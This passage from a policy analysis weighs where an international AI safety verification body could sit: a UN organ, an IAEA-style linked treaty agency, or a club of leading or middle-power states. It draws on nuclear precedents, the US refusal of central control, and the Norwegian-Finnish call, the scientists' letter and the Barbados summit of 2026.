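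Some Chinese institutions support a UN-centred system. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written mainly by researchers in Beijing, argues that fragmented rules can't contain risks that cross borders. Its contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud and Tencent. This is evidence of interest, but it falls well short of a promise by the Chinese government to let inspectors into those companies' data centres.

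Money would be another difficulty. The UN cut its regular budget for 2026 and abolished nearly 3,000 posts, so its member states might not want to pay for hundreds of specialised inspectors. Developers would also worry about showing their secrets to staff from rival countries, although any agency with worldwide membership would face that problem.

### The case for a linked agency

The argument for a linked agency has four steps:

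1. Inspectors need a right of entry, which states normally grant only by treaty.
2. States will grant it more readily if they help to govern the agency.
3. The agency must be able to find a breach without the accused state's agreement.
4. Someone with the power to act must then receive the finding.

The first step is sound, and the North Korean case shows why the third step matters. The Board could publish an unwelcome finding despite China's opposition. A later veto in the Council would have been a public refusal to act on that finding, which is more embarrassing than quietly blocking its publication.

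The second step could work against the agency. If the United States and China sat on its board, they would have many ways to discourage other members from voting against them. Members would need more courage to find against the host of the world's largest AI companies than the Board needed in 1993 to find against a poor and isolated state.

The fourth step is the weakest for AI because of the Security Council veto. The treaty could partly solve this by setting penalties that don't depend on the Council, such as a ban on chip sales to any state that the board finds in breach. This would combine nuclear-style inspection with aviation-style enforcement, but the ban would have little effect on a state that makes its own advanced chips.

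A treaty would take time too. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA's statute took effect in July 1957. If an AI agency proposed in December 2026 took as long, it would open in mid-2030.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and recommends a treaty that would use existing institutions. Developers using more than a set level of computing power would have to undergo audits overseen by a network of AI safety institutes. The network could order a pause if it judged the risk unacceptable. Using existing institutes would save years of recruitment, but the American and Chinese governments would have to accept orders from a network that includes each other's institutes.

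### The case for a club of leading AI states

A club looks attractive because few states have anything to inspect. Belfield points out that many steps in making advanced AI chips involve only one to three companies, so the governments with power over those companies could together control most frontier training.

Small groups of countries can act quickly. *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, an opinion article in IPS Journal by a former OECD chief of staff, gives the International Energy Agency as an example. Oil-importing countries founded it within the OECD in November 1974, 13 months after the Arab oil embargo began. But they wanted protection from a shared outside threat, whereas a similar group for AI would have to inspect its own members.

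Supporters also expect a club to keep secrets better and have fewer vetoes, but both advantages depend on who belongs. A club without China could protect American secrets fairly well but couldn't inspect Chinese laboratories. Admitting China would allow inspections in both countries but put those secrets at risk again. Six states would have fewer vetoes than 38, but the vetoes most likely to matter would remain.

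The nuclear precedent is discouraging. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works on what AI policy can learn from nuclear history. Several discuss the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which the United States offered to hand its atomic technology to an international authority. The plan would also have stopped any state from using its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. One of the works argues that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other states from getting the bomb.

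The United States and China may not yet feel equally vulnerable to AI. If they ever do, they might not need an agency. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases for 13 years without an international body. Direct inspection between two countries is the quickest form of verification, but other countries would have to trust what the two governments chose to tell them.

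Hatz also warns that clubs of advanced states can deepen the divide between countries that have a technology and those that don't. Renata Dwan, a senior fellow at the UN Foundation who worked on the Global Digital Compact, told Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that some developing countries had asked during the Compact talks whether "safety" was a way to deny them access, like another non-proliferation treaty. Dwan thinks governments now agree more on the need to manage risks. A chip agreement like Belfield's could easily revive that suspicion among developing countries.

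A club could also consist of countries that mainly buy AI. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal for such a club by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr. States such as India, Japan and Brazil, along with EU members, would make access to their combined markets depend on tests before release and independent audits. The club wouldn't need the United States or China as members. Like the EU's AI Act, it would miss models that a company uses only internally.

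### The American refusal

In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI. An executive order in June 2026 also rejected "overly burdensome regulation", according to Mail & Guardian.

Some Americans worry that binding limits would slow American companies while China carried on. That fear is reasonable if nobody checks compliance. Verification is meant to remove it by letting each side learn early if the other is cheating. Mistrust between the two countries is therefore a reason to want inspectors, even though it makes agreeing on them harder.

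The American refusal affects all three placements, since no agency can enter an American data centre without American consent. But it is probably the biggest obstacle for a UN organ, where the United States could be outvoted on the agency's rules and budget. The United States might prefer a treaty agency whose terms it had helped to write, or direct talks with China. Kratsios objected to centralised control, and an agency that only reported what it saw would conflict less with that objection than one that could order a pause.

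### Three proposals from the autumn of 2026

The 22 leaders who first signed the Norwegian-Finnish call of 21 September came from the European Commission and 20 states, including Germany, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. By November, 32 states and the Commission had signed, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks UN member states to "explore" an institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Its signatories also want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with enough access for independent evaluators.

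This wording fits all three placements. It is addressed to UN members, who could found the institution inside the organisation or by a separate treaty. "Enable verification" could mean sending inspectors or only approving other people's methods. Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre compared the institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), so he may want a linked agency. The other leaders did not endorse that comparison. Governments would also have to negotiate the thresholds, as Hindustan Times notes.

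Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI, signed the scientists' letter of 13 October. The signatories want a body that would set containment standards for models with advanced hacking abilities and keep a register of security incidents, eventually making the register public. Developers would at first have to keep such models on computers with no connection to outside networks.

This job is narrower than the one Norway and Finland describe, and probably easier to start, because inspectors can check whether a computer has an outside connection more easily than whether a model is safe. But according to Report, which relays Reuters, the scientists called only for "an international body" and did not say who should found or host it. Not every government sees a need for one. A few days earlier, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had said that the bloc's own AI Act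 was enough to deal with rogue AI systems.

The third proposal came from a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November. Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. He and the Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, issued the call as hosts, so no state committed itself by attending.

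The allAfrica article *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that the proposed framework would cover shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said beforehand that it would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. If so, its overseers would have a right to enter laboratories only if national laws gave them one.

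Guterres also said he didn't want a one-size-fits-all model. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) lists comparable assessments and common terminology among his aims for the summit. This approach sounds closer to aviation, where national authorities do the inspecting, than to the IAEA. Gill told Goldberg, in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, that risks arise wherever people use AI without safeguards, not only at the frontier. IAEA-style inspectors would rarely visit those places, so a national regulator would matter more there.

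Mottley was also interested in market power. She agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a developer's models in an emergency, and said this had to be a condition of the sale. Barbados is too small to impose such a condition alone. In a video message to the summit, French President Emmanuel Macron argued that developers should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before selling in a market, which would work better if large economies imposed the requirement together.

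Finnish minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded the Norwegian-Finnish call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. However, the summit produced no plan for the institution the call had asked states to explore, and the hosts' declaration contained no firm funding. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. It also cites an article in which Dwan and Gill point out that neither country had supported earlier central safety initiatives. Gill helped to organise the summit, so he had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

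Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to continue work on the framework. LaForge and Orr suggest that middle powers prepare a common position for the next AI summit, in Geneva in June 2027, five months before Guterres's deadline. Governments haven't yet decided whether the overseers he wants would work for the UN.
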